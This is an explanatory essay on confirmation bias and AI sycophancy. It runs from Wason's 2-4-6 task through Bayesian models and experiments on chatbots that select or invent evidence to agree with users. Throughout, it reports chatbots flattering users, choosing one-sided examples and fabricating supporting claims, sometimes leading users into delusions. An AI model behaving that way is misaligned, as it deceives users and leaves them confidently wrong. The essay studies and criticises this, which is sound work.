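Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, devised a puzzle in which a wrong idea can pass every test the participant thinks of. The experimenter tells her that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule, which she has to discover by proposing triples of her own. The experimenter says whether each one fits, and she announces the rule when she feels sure.

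A typical participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". She tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104, and the experimenter says that each one fits. She then announces her rule, but it is wrong, because the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of Wason's 29 participants found the real rule without first announcing a wrong one, and nine announced two or more wrong rules.

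All three of her triples fit both her rule and the rule "increasing numbers". Each "yes" was therefore equally likely under either rule (a likelihood ratio of 1), and a thousand more like it would not help her choose between them. Trying 1-2-3 would have distinguished the two, because her rule predicts a "no" and the experimenter would have said "yes".

Her three tests did give her some information, because the success of 8-10-12 rules out some narrower ideas, such as "the second number is twice the first". In 1962 N. E. Wetherick objected that Wason could not tell what participants were trying to do. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be looking for support for "numbers going up by two" or trying to eliminate "even numbers in increasing order". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, and concluded that some participants understood the idea of trying to prove themselves wrong but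 many did not. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* notes that people can also solve the puzzle without trying to refute their own guesses.

#### When looking for a "yes" makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is better described as a positive test strategy. People test a hypothesis on cases where they expect to find what they are looking for. Such a test can still prove them wrong, because they may not find it.

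Testing a hypothesis by looking where it predicts a "yes" often works well when the thing in question is rare. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain rash, and a doctor suspects that touching a particular plant causes it. If she examines twenty people who have touched the plant, she will probably find several rashes if she is right and none if she is wrong. Examining twenty people who have not touched it would teach her almost nothing, because she would probably find no rashes in either case.

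Positive testing fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule and lies entirely inside it, as "even numbers going up by two" lies inside "increasing numbers". Every case that fits the guess then also fits the real rule, so no positive test can expose the error, and a long run of successes looks the same whether the guess is correct or too narrow. If a participant had instead guessed "increasing numbers" when the real rule was "even numbers going up by two", a positive test such as 1-5-9 would have exposed her mistake immediately.

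### Questions that a fake would also answer well

A user who tests an AI's claimed power can easily end up in the same position as Wason's participants. Suppose a chatbot claims it can read character with superhuman skill, and she asks it to describe her. It replies that she is more sensitive than she lets people see and sometimes doubts her past decisions. She is astonished by how well this fits.

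Bertram Forer showed in 1949 that people readily accept a personality sketch as an accurate portrait of themselves, with little thought about whether it would fit other people equally well. Nickerson applies the same point to mind readers and psychics, whose clients may notice only the statements that turn out to be true. Clients may also consider how likely those statements would be if the psychic had a gift, but not how likely they would be if the psychic had none.

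If a chatbot with a superhuman gift and an ordinary chatbot would each produce a convincing portrait 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1. A user who began by thinking there was a 1% chance that the chatbot had the gift should still think so after seeing a portrait, however moving or detailed it is. Her estimate should also stay the same if she asks for ten more portraits and admires them all.

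Impressive answers can mislead people who compare them with what a stranger or an older computer could do, rather than with what an ordinary chatbot can do. A user may be right that no stranger could have described her so well, and that no computer could have done it ten years ago. But an ordinary chatbot has been trained on enormous quantities of writing about people and may also have months of her messages to draw on, so it might describe her just as well without any superhuman gift. Similarly, a brilliant explanation of why share prices fell last week does not show that a system can predict next week's prices, because ordinary systems can explain the past too. Asking for next week's prices is a better test, since a system without foresight would usually get them wrong.

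People can easily become quite confident from answers that an ordinary chatbot could also have given. Nickerson cites research by Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg suggesting that people generally need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it. He also describes a mock jury trial in which people who built a single account of what had happened were more confident in their decisions than people who tried to weigh both sides. A user who collects many impressive answers that all fit one story will probably feel surer of it than someone who spends the same time looking for problems with it.

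### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

Wason's participants chose poor tests, but the experimenter answered honestly, whatever the participants hoped to hear. Chatbot users often let the chatbot choose the evidence for them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) compares this with using a search engine. People who wonder about coffee tend to search for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", without noticing that the wording favours one answer. The search engine then selects from existing pages, whereas a chatbot can write new material to suit the user's idea.

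Batista and Griffiths asked what would happen to a perfectly rational user if a chatbot chose its examples to match her guess. In a simple version of their argument, 1,000 people want to know whether a bag holds mostly red beads (80% red and 20% blue) or mostly blue (the reverse). An early clue has left each of them 60% confident that it is mostly red. Each tells a chatbot her guess, and they guess in proportion to their confidence, so 600 say red and 400 say blue. The chatbot then appears to draw beads from the bag, but it actually draws them from an imaginary bag of the kind each user guessed.

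A user who guessed red and then sees a red bead correctly applies Bayes' rule and raises her confidence from 60% to about 86%. A blue bead would instead lower it to about 27%. But the chatbot draws for her from a mostly red bag, so she keeps seeing red beads and eventually becomes almost certain. The same happens in reverse to users who guessed blue, leaving 600 people almost sure that the bag is mostly red and 400 almost sure that it is mostly blue. The contents of the real bag have made no difference, and the average confidence in red is still 60%.

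#### The derivation

In the general version, *h* stands for any hypothesis, d₀ for what the user knows at the start and p(h|d₀) for how strongly she believes *h* on that basis. She picks a working hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot supplies a piece of data, d₁, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

p(h|d₀,d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀)

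The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ she considers possible, and it equals the overall probability she would give to seeing d₁.

An honest chatbot ignores h* and draws its data from the real process. After *n* pieces of data, the logarithm of her belief in each hypothesis h is log p(h|d₀) plus the sum of log p(dᵢ|h), up to a constant shared by all hypotheses. As *n* grows, the sum dominates and her starting belief matters less. Her belief concentrates on the hypothesis that gives the real data the highest average log probability, and if one of her hypotheses is true, her belief in it approaches 100%.

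A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from p(d|h*), the data that her own hypothesis predicts. To find what happens on average, Batista and Griffiths average her new belief over every h* she might have picked and every d₁ she might then have seen. The probability that a given d₁ appears is now Σ p(d₁|h*) p(h*|d₀), which is the same as the sum on the bottom of Bayes' rule. The two cancel, and this remains:

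Σ p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) = p(h|d₀)

This sum runs over all possible data, whose probabilities under *h* add up to 1, so the user's average belief after the conversation equals her belief before it. But an individual user keeps receiving data from p(d|h*), and she chose h* before the chatbot had shown her anything. Her belief concentrates more and more on h*, by the same reasoning that led the honest chatbot's user to the truth.

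This argument does not require the user to have confirmation bias. She does not avoid unwelcome evidence, forget it or explain it away. Her only error is to assume that the data come from the world when they depend on what she has said. If she knew how the chatbot chose them, she would give them a likelihood ratio of 1.

Users get no nearer the truth on average, but this result depends on their picking hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 1,000 people in the bead example had instead named the colour they thought more likely, all of them would have ended up almost certain of red. When the bag is mostly blue, this would leave them further from the truth than when they started.

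#### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths then gave a version of Wason's puzzle to 557 people recruited online, who talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the real rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new triple, whereas Wason's participants had proposed their own.

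Participants met one of five versions of the chatbot. These are the results for four of them:

| Chatbot | How it chose the new triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
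| Default | No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which triples to give. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule.

People who saw random triples were five times as likely to discover the rule as people who used the default chatbot. Most still failed, but they usually realised they did not know the answer. Users of the default chatbot failed more often and became more confident. Their rates of discovery and levels of confidence were statistically equivalent to those of people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, within a margin of half a standard deviation.

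The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery, since users of the openly flattering chatbot found the rule at least as often as users of the default one. The confirming chatbot's examples were all true. If a participant guessed "numbers that go up by two", it might offer 8-10-12, which fits the actual rule. Checking each example for accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because people were misled by the absence of triples such as 12-4-30, which does not go up by two.

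Discovery rates with the confirming and disconfirming chatbots differed by 5.7 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted a difference. One possible reason is that a triple can contradict one guess and suggest another that is also too narrow. For example, the disconfirming chatbot might answer the guess "increases by two" with 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps. A random list also breaks patterns that nobody has mentioned. The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but the difference was only just significant on the planned one-sided test.

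Participants also dropped out of the random group more often, with 16.1% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who felt lost may have been the most likely to leave, but this probably does not explain the main results. Even if a sixth of the random group had left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the whole group would still have found the rule. If everyone without a final rating had kept the same confidence throughout, average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

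It is unclear how far the findings apply outside the laboratory. The puzzle was abstract, took about five minutes and had low stakes. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs, because these are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects. They also tested only one model and do not know why it behaved as it did. Its training may have favoured agreement because people like it, or the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples.

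### If you already hope, or fear, that an AI is superhuman

In the experiment the chatbot chose the examples, so the participants' own search habits had little chance to affect the results. In an ordinary conversation, the chatbot's choices and the user's search habits can both affect what the user sees. A man who hopes that his chatbot is more than a chatbot may ask it for signs of a deeper intelligence. His question invites a "yes" and reveals what he is looking for, and the chatbot can then supply moments from their earlier conversations that fit the idea. He may remember the striking ones and forget the hundreds of ordinary replies.

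Fear can have the same effect as hope. Nickerson describes how people who worry about their health notice bodily sensations that others ignore, and how reading about a disease can make this worse by telling them which symptoms to look for. The body produces odd sensations all the time. Chatbots also often behave oddly, such as by suddenly changing tone, refusing to answer or making a strange remark about themselves. Someone who has read that a superhuman AI might hide its abilities may see each of these as a symptom. But ordinary chatbots do these things too, so this behaviour is poor evidence of hidden abilities.

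A fearful user may also count opposite answers as support for the same belief. If she asks a chatbot whether it has secret powers, she may treat a "yes" as a confession and a "no" as concealment. The two answers cannot both raise her confidence, because her confidence before she asks must equal the average of her possible confidence levels afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Her question tests the belief only if one of the answers would lower her confidence. Suppose she is 10% confident that the chatbot has secret powers and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will say so. If a "yes" would raise her confidence to 30%, a "no" must lower it to 5%.

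People can often correct for confirmation bias when something prompts them to. Nickerson cites a study by David Perkins and colleagues in which participants rarely offered reasons against their own side of an argument, but could give them when the researchers explicitly asked. A user who thinks a chatbot has just shown a superhuman power could ask herself what an ordinary chatbot would probably have said. She could also ask a different chatbot the same question, without telling it what she hopes or fears.

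## Can an agreeable chatbot lead a careful person into a false belief?

A user who knows about confirmation bias may still go wrong if she relies on the chatbot for her facts. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, a perfectly rational user became certain of her first guess because the chatbot chose examples to fit it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user whose opinion changes as she talks, while the chatbot keeps agreeing with her current view. The researchers wanted to explain how people such as Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks could become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Many commentators had blamed sycophancy, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had shown formally how it could have this effect.

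### A conversation in four steps

The model has a user, a bot and one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model the true answer is "safe", but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
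2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, such as two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot picks one thing to report. With probability π it replies sycophantically, which means that it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents something if neither fact will do. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
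4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, ranges from 0 (an honest bot) to 1 (a bot that always validates the user). The bot's rule favours neither "safe" nor "dangerous". The user reasons perfectly, except that she naively believes every reply is a true fact picked at random.

Each reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for her (3/5 divided by 2/5), in favour of one answer or the other. A reply for "safe" cancels a reply for "dangerous", so her belief depends only on how many more she has heard for one answer:

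| Extra replies for "dangerous" | Odds on "dangerous" | Her confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | about 5 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | about 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | about 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | about 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes 99% confident in the false answer, because she might then do something dangerous, such as cancel a vaccination. She reaches that level once she has received twelve more replies supporting the false answer than opposing it.

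The first few replies matter most because they affect what she says next. Suppose π is 1 and she happens to begin by saying that vaccines are dangerous. The bot agrees, her confidence rises to 60%, and she is now more likely to say the same thing again. Under these rules, she has about a 74% chance of ending up 99% confident in the falsehood after one such reply, and about a 90% chance after two in a row.

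### What happened in the simulations

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an honest bot. They can still happen if a user hears an unlucky run of misleading facts, but the calculated chance is below 1%. Spirals became more common as π rose, and the increase was statistically significant even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the users became at least 99% confident in the falsehood. The other half became just as confident in the truth, but with no better reason, since the bot's replies no longer depended on the facts.

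Invented evidence could mislead people even without sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up claims at random, whatever the user thought. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above 0. A random claim may push the user towards the falsehood, but her new opinion doesn't make the next claim more likely to push her the same way.

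The value of π for a real chatbot is hard to estimate. Chandra and colleagues give a rough estimate of 50–70%, based on a study called SycEval. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, SycEval tested chatbots on mathematics and medicine and counted 58% of interactions as sycophantic, including some where the chatbot gave way to a user who was right. Giving way to a correct user is different from inventing evidence for whatever she says, so the simulations are better evidence about how a spiral could work than about how many real users will have one.

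### Would true facts or a warning help?

As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues tried a bot that could report only true facts but still chose the one that best supported the user's opinion. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1.

An honest bot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. If the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic bot reports a misleading fact unless both of its facts point to "safe", which raises the figure to 64%. If she says that vaccines are safe, the figure falls to 16%. When the bot is always sycophantic (π = 1), most replies will support the falsehood once she is more than about 71% confident in it. With a bot that invents evidence, the threshold is 50%. Truthfulness helps because she has to see more misleading facts by chance early on to reach the higher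 threshold.

The other remedy is to warn the user. She then knows how a sycophantic bot behaves but not how sycophantic this one is (π), so she estimates π from its replies while also trying to answer the question about vaccines. The warning made spirals much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an honest bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined from about 0.6 upwards because she could quickly recognise a bot that agreed with nearly everything.

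Combining the remedies did not remove the effect either. Warned users who talked to a truthful bot still spiralled significantly more often than with an honest bot once π reached 0.2. The truthful bot misled warned users more often than the inventing bot, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

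But the danger to the warned user is small. Evidence that favours a claim by 99 to 1 is 99 times less likely to turn up when the claim is false than when it is true. So a user who starts at 50% and understands the bot correctly will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π she thought possible. The naive user's risk can be as high as 50% because she is wrongly certain that the bot is impartial. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" therefore suggests more than the simulations found, at least if an ideal reasoner would allow for flattery. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies sometimes leave only a small increase in risk, but reply that small risks matter when a billion people use chatbots.

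### What the model leaves out

The user in these simulations starts undecided, but most people are sceptical of the more extraordinary claims about AI. Suppose she starts with 1% confidence that her chatbot has a superhuman power. To reach 99%, she would need about 23 more replies supporting the claim than opposing it. Supporting replies would be rare, because she would say that the chatbot has no such power in 99 rounds out of 100, and a sycophantic bot would agree with her. An agreeable chatbot reinforces doubt as readily as belief. In the model, the danger is greatest for someone who already half-believes the claim, perhaps because she hopes it is true. The model does not cover a chatbot that raises the idea itself, because its bot only responds to the user's opinion.

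Each reply in the model also concerns newly drawn facts, so the user is right to count it as separate evidence. Real chatbots, however, often restate an earlier point in new words.

The bot's sycophancy rate also stays fixed throughout a conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts its sycophancy to the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster.

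Probably the most important omission is that the user never asks a friend, looks anything up or tests the claim. *Teacher Knows It Best* notes that all earlier models had this limitation, and examines whether a few informed and well-connected people could stop false beliefs from spreading through a social network. In another mathematical follow-up, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), genuine outside information can dislodge a belief that has become rigid.

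Outside checks work much better early on. Suppose again that a system with the claimed power passes a test 90% of the time and a system without it passes 5% of the time. A user who is 60% confident in the power and sees the AI fail this test should drop to about 14%. If flattery has already raised her confidence to 99%, correct reasoning would take her only to about 91% after one failure, about 52% after a second independent failure, and about 10% after a third.

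Some evidence from real conversations suggests that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted the logs much better than one that left out the chatbots' influence on users. This supports the feedback that Chandra and colleagues describe, but the logs were chosen because they contained delusions, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

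### An experiment with thirty decisions

Advice from a sycophantic AI usually did not entrench people's views in a study of a wide range of decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,500 participants and used 30 tasks that economists and other social scientists often study, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with someone else. Each participant did ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then decided without a chat, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with a version that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

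The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It was also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices if they talked to it than if they had no chat. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices vary).

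Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict the result, and 82.3% thought the AI would push people further towards their initial leanings. It did so significantly in only one of the 30 tasks, and had the opposite effect in ten.

Sycophancy did affect the participants. The more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points, compared with 29 for the ordinary model, and it brought people's choices together significantly less. But even this version didn't leave them further apart than no chat would have.

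Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the useful information in the advice outweighed the bias. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary model made participants 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. It also made them more confident, both in those tasks and in tasks that depended on personal preference.

A biased adviser can have this effect if the user already knows most of the arguments on her own side. Someone inclined to invest cautiously has probably thought about the risk of losing money, so a reminder should hardly move her. But an argument for investing more may be new to her, and one new argument can matter more than several familiar ones. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, each reply contains a single fact that is new to the user, and a sycophantic reply from the inventing bot never contains a fact against her view.

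### Certainty and trust after a sycophantic chat

Experiments on political attitudes and personal quarrels have found more harm. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot validated some participants' views on gun control and challenged others'. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot when it had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

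According to Iyer, people who talked to the validating chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made people 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

Rathje and colleagues then separated flattery from information by having some chatbots give facts and others only agree or disagree. The validating chatbot led to more extreme attitudes than the challenging one when both supplied facts, but not when neither did. Flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' finding that one-sided examples did more harm than praise did, and the simulations in which a bot misled people with selected true facts.

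In the most realistic experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

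In a real quarrel, nobody can be sure that the higher rating was wrong, because the AI and the researchers heard only one side. Two other experiments therefore used invented versions of disputes in which users of an online forum had judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a single reply. Replies that endorsed their behavior made them feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. But people change their minds more easily about an imaginary quarrel than about one of their own.

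Conlon and Schwardmann object that these experiments compared an AI that endorsed people with one that disapproved of them, and included no group that decided without AI. The disapproving AI may have caused some of the difference by making people more modest. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

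In the experiment on real quarrels, people also trusted the AI's ability and integrity 6–9% more when it endorsed them, and they were more inclined to use it again. Participants frequently described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues found that people saw validating chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased. This perception could seriously weaken the protection that a warned user has in Chandra and colleagues' model. That protection depends on her treating frequent agreement as a sign of bias. If she takes it as a sign of good judgement, she will give the next reply more weight when she should give it less.

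People seem to want only so much agreement. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, compared replies with five degrees of validation and found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Obvious flattery can put people off, but the ordinary AI's level of flattery apparently does not.

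### Do people notice?

Some users do notice when a chatbot is flattering them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large online forum about ChatGPT. Some users became suspicious when the chatbot extravagantly praised even trivial questions. Others tested it on something they already understood, such as a deliberately bad business plan, or noticed that its answer changed with the wording of the question. Users also compared its replies with those of other chatbots, search engines and books, and some pretended to be a different person.

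These methods are sensible, and several involve looking outside the conversation. But people who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it already, so it is impossible to tell from the forum how many others have not. Some users also welcomed the sycophancy, especially those who were isolated or coping with trauma.

Suspecting a chatbot of sycophancy may not be enough to protect someone. Chandra and colleagues report that Torres and Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of it but continued to spiral. Cheng and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale when they told some participants that a reply about a quarrel came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

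Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show why developers may have little reason to change an agreeable chatbot. They gave one AI model different instructions and measured how often it stayed accurate when a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with these three versions and a fourth that flattered more mildly, and rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

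The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their views than people who talked to the ordinary one. This suggests that an ordinary chatbot may do harm by leaving people as certain as they were, when a more accurate one would have made them less sure.

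### Agreement is different from persuasion

A chatbot can flatter someone while arguing against her. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain either talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes or recorded their own views without an AI. The topic was whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and the study measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved almost one point towards that view. When they told the model to maintain the opposite, opinions moved about 0.4 points the other way. With no assigned position, the model still shifted opinions about 0.4 points towards "not far enough", and more among people who had disagreed with that view.

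A chatbot that only reinforced each person's opinion would not have moved people in one direction like this. Yet the researchers classed 87–98% of the conversations as sycophantic, because the model praised people's views or softened its disagreement until it was barely noticeable. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but it was associated with people feeling that the model was persuasive and agreed with them. People may therefore be poor judges of whether a chatbot has changed their minds.

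The lack of a link between sycophancy and opinion change is only weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't change opinions, because only about one conversation in ten lacked sycophancy and the researchers did not assign it at random. The result does fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that facts shift attitudes and flattery makes the conversation pleasant. Flattery may still matter if it keeps someone talking to a chatbot long enough for its arguments to change her mind.

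### Why the findings differ

The length of the conversation explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Cheng and colleagues' participants had eight rounds with the AI and Naveed and Fain's had at most seven on each topic, while the simulations ran for 100. Yet eight agreeing replies would take the simulated user from 50% to 96% certainty, whereas real people became only a few points more certain after a short chat about gun control. Either real people give each reply much less weight than the simulated user does, or they already have settled opinions that a few replies can't shift much. In either case, making most people certain of a falsehood would take far more than twelve replies. None of these experiments followed anyone through the hundreds of messages that some users exchange with a chatbot.

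The effect of a chatbot's agreement also depends on the kind of claim. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI could often improve a decision by explaining a calculation or mentioning something the participant had overlooked. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot knows only what she has told it. If it claims to be conscious, or to have chosen her for a special purpose, there may be no outside facts it could report even if it were honest. In such cases, the user gets much less information that could counteract the chatbot's agreement.

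Even when outside facts could correct a false belief, the user still has to come across them. If she wrongly forecasts tomorrow's share prices, she will find out tomorrow, but she can go on believing a flawed theory of physics for months if she shows it only to the chatbot. Friends or coworkers might catch the mistake sooner, but Ibrahim and colleagues report that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time, which could make her less likely to ask.

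Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. Suppose an AI slightly improves most people's decisions but leads one user in 10,000 into a delusion. An experiment with 1,500 participants would probably include no such person, and one case would hardly change the average. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is good evidence that AI advice doesn't generally entrench people's views, but it cannot rule out severe harm to a few. Logs of delusional conversations show what severe cases look like, but not how common they are. In the logs examined by *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

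Chatbots may also behave differently late in a long conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their model with 54 others and found it about as sycophantic as the average, but they looked only at the first reply to a standard opening message. A model that gives balanced advice in its first reply might be much less balanced after a user has spent weeks telling it about her discovery.

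## Do people believe a claim more readily because a machine makes it?

People may believe a claim because an AI made it, before they consider whether it makes sense. They find meaningless statements more credible when told that a scientist wrote them, and AI may have acquired similar prestige. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to present the same claim as coming from a machine and from another source. In practice, the wording and quality of the advice often change along with the source, so it can be hard to tell what people are responding to.

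### Predictions from an AI, the stars and a personality test

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, came fairly close to such a test. They asked 238 people when and where they were born, gave them a short personality test based on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, and had them play a game in which they invested an imaginary $10,000 over ten rounds. Each participant then read three predictions about their future investing, which supposedly came from astrology, the personality test and an AI model. In fact, the researchers had written the predictions in advance, and nothing the participants did affected them. All three predictions described half the participants as rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half as impulsive investors who would do worse than average.

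Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including whether they were convincing and accurate, which the researchers call validity. A favourable prediction from the AI scored 5.10 in the researchers' statistical model, well above the midpoint of 4. (This baseline is for women with a bachelor's degree.) Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality test about the same as the AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, with no detectable difference between sources in the size of the drop. Combining these estimates gives approximate ratings for each case:

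| Supposed source | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Personality test | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Astrology | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Whether the prediction was welcome mattered more than whether it came from an AI or astrology. Lee (2024) finds in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* that favourable predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful to the same 238 people. Some of this may be reasonable, because a person who has always been careful with money has grounds to doubt that she is impulsive. But people without such grounds may also doubt bad news, and they are unlikely to look hard for mistakes in a machine's praise.

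Lee and colleagues connect their findings to research on a placebo effect of AI. A patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill because she expects to, and users may similarly trust an AI system because of how someone has described it, regardless of what it can do. No AI had analysed anybody's investments in this experiment, so the ratings could not have been based on its performance.

#### Who believed the predictions

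People who found the astrological and personality-based predictions believable also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of "rational superstition", in which people trust a technology by intuition even though they think of it as scientific. A simpler explanation for at least some of the correlation is that the three predictions, apart from their opening sentences, made much the same claims about the same person. Anyone who thought the description fitted therefore had a reason to rate all three highly.

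Participants who scored 20 points (one standard deviation) higher on a questionnaire about paranormal belief also rated the validity of the AI's prediction about 0.4 points higher. The questionnaire covered belief in God and heaven as well as astral projection and unlucky black cats, so people with high scores are not necessarily superstitious. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also gave higher validity ratings, by about 0.35 points per standard deviation.

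The researchers expected analytic thinkers to trust the AI more than astrology, but found no evidence of it. They measured analytic thinking by asking people how much they enjoy mental effort and by giving them short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a runner who passes the person in second place is now second, although many people say first. Higher scorers did not rate any of the predictions as significantly more or less valid than lower scorers did. This may be because a puzzle contains the information needed to catch the mistake, while nothing in a flattering prediction about next year's investments shows that it is false.

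People who described themselves as gullible were no more likely to believe the predictions either, but participants answered the gullibility questionnaire after rating the predictions and may not have wanted to admit to being easily fooled. People who were more interested in their own investing did rate the predictions as more valid, by 0.27 for each extra point of interest on a five-point scale.

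#### What the ratings leave open

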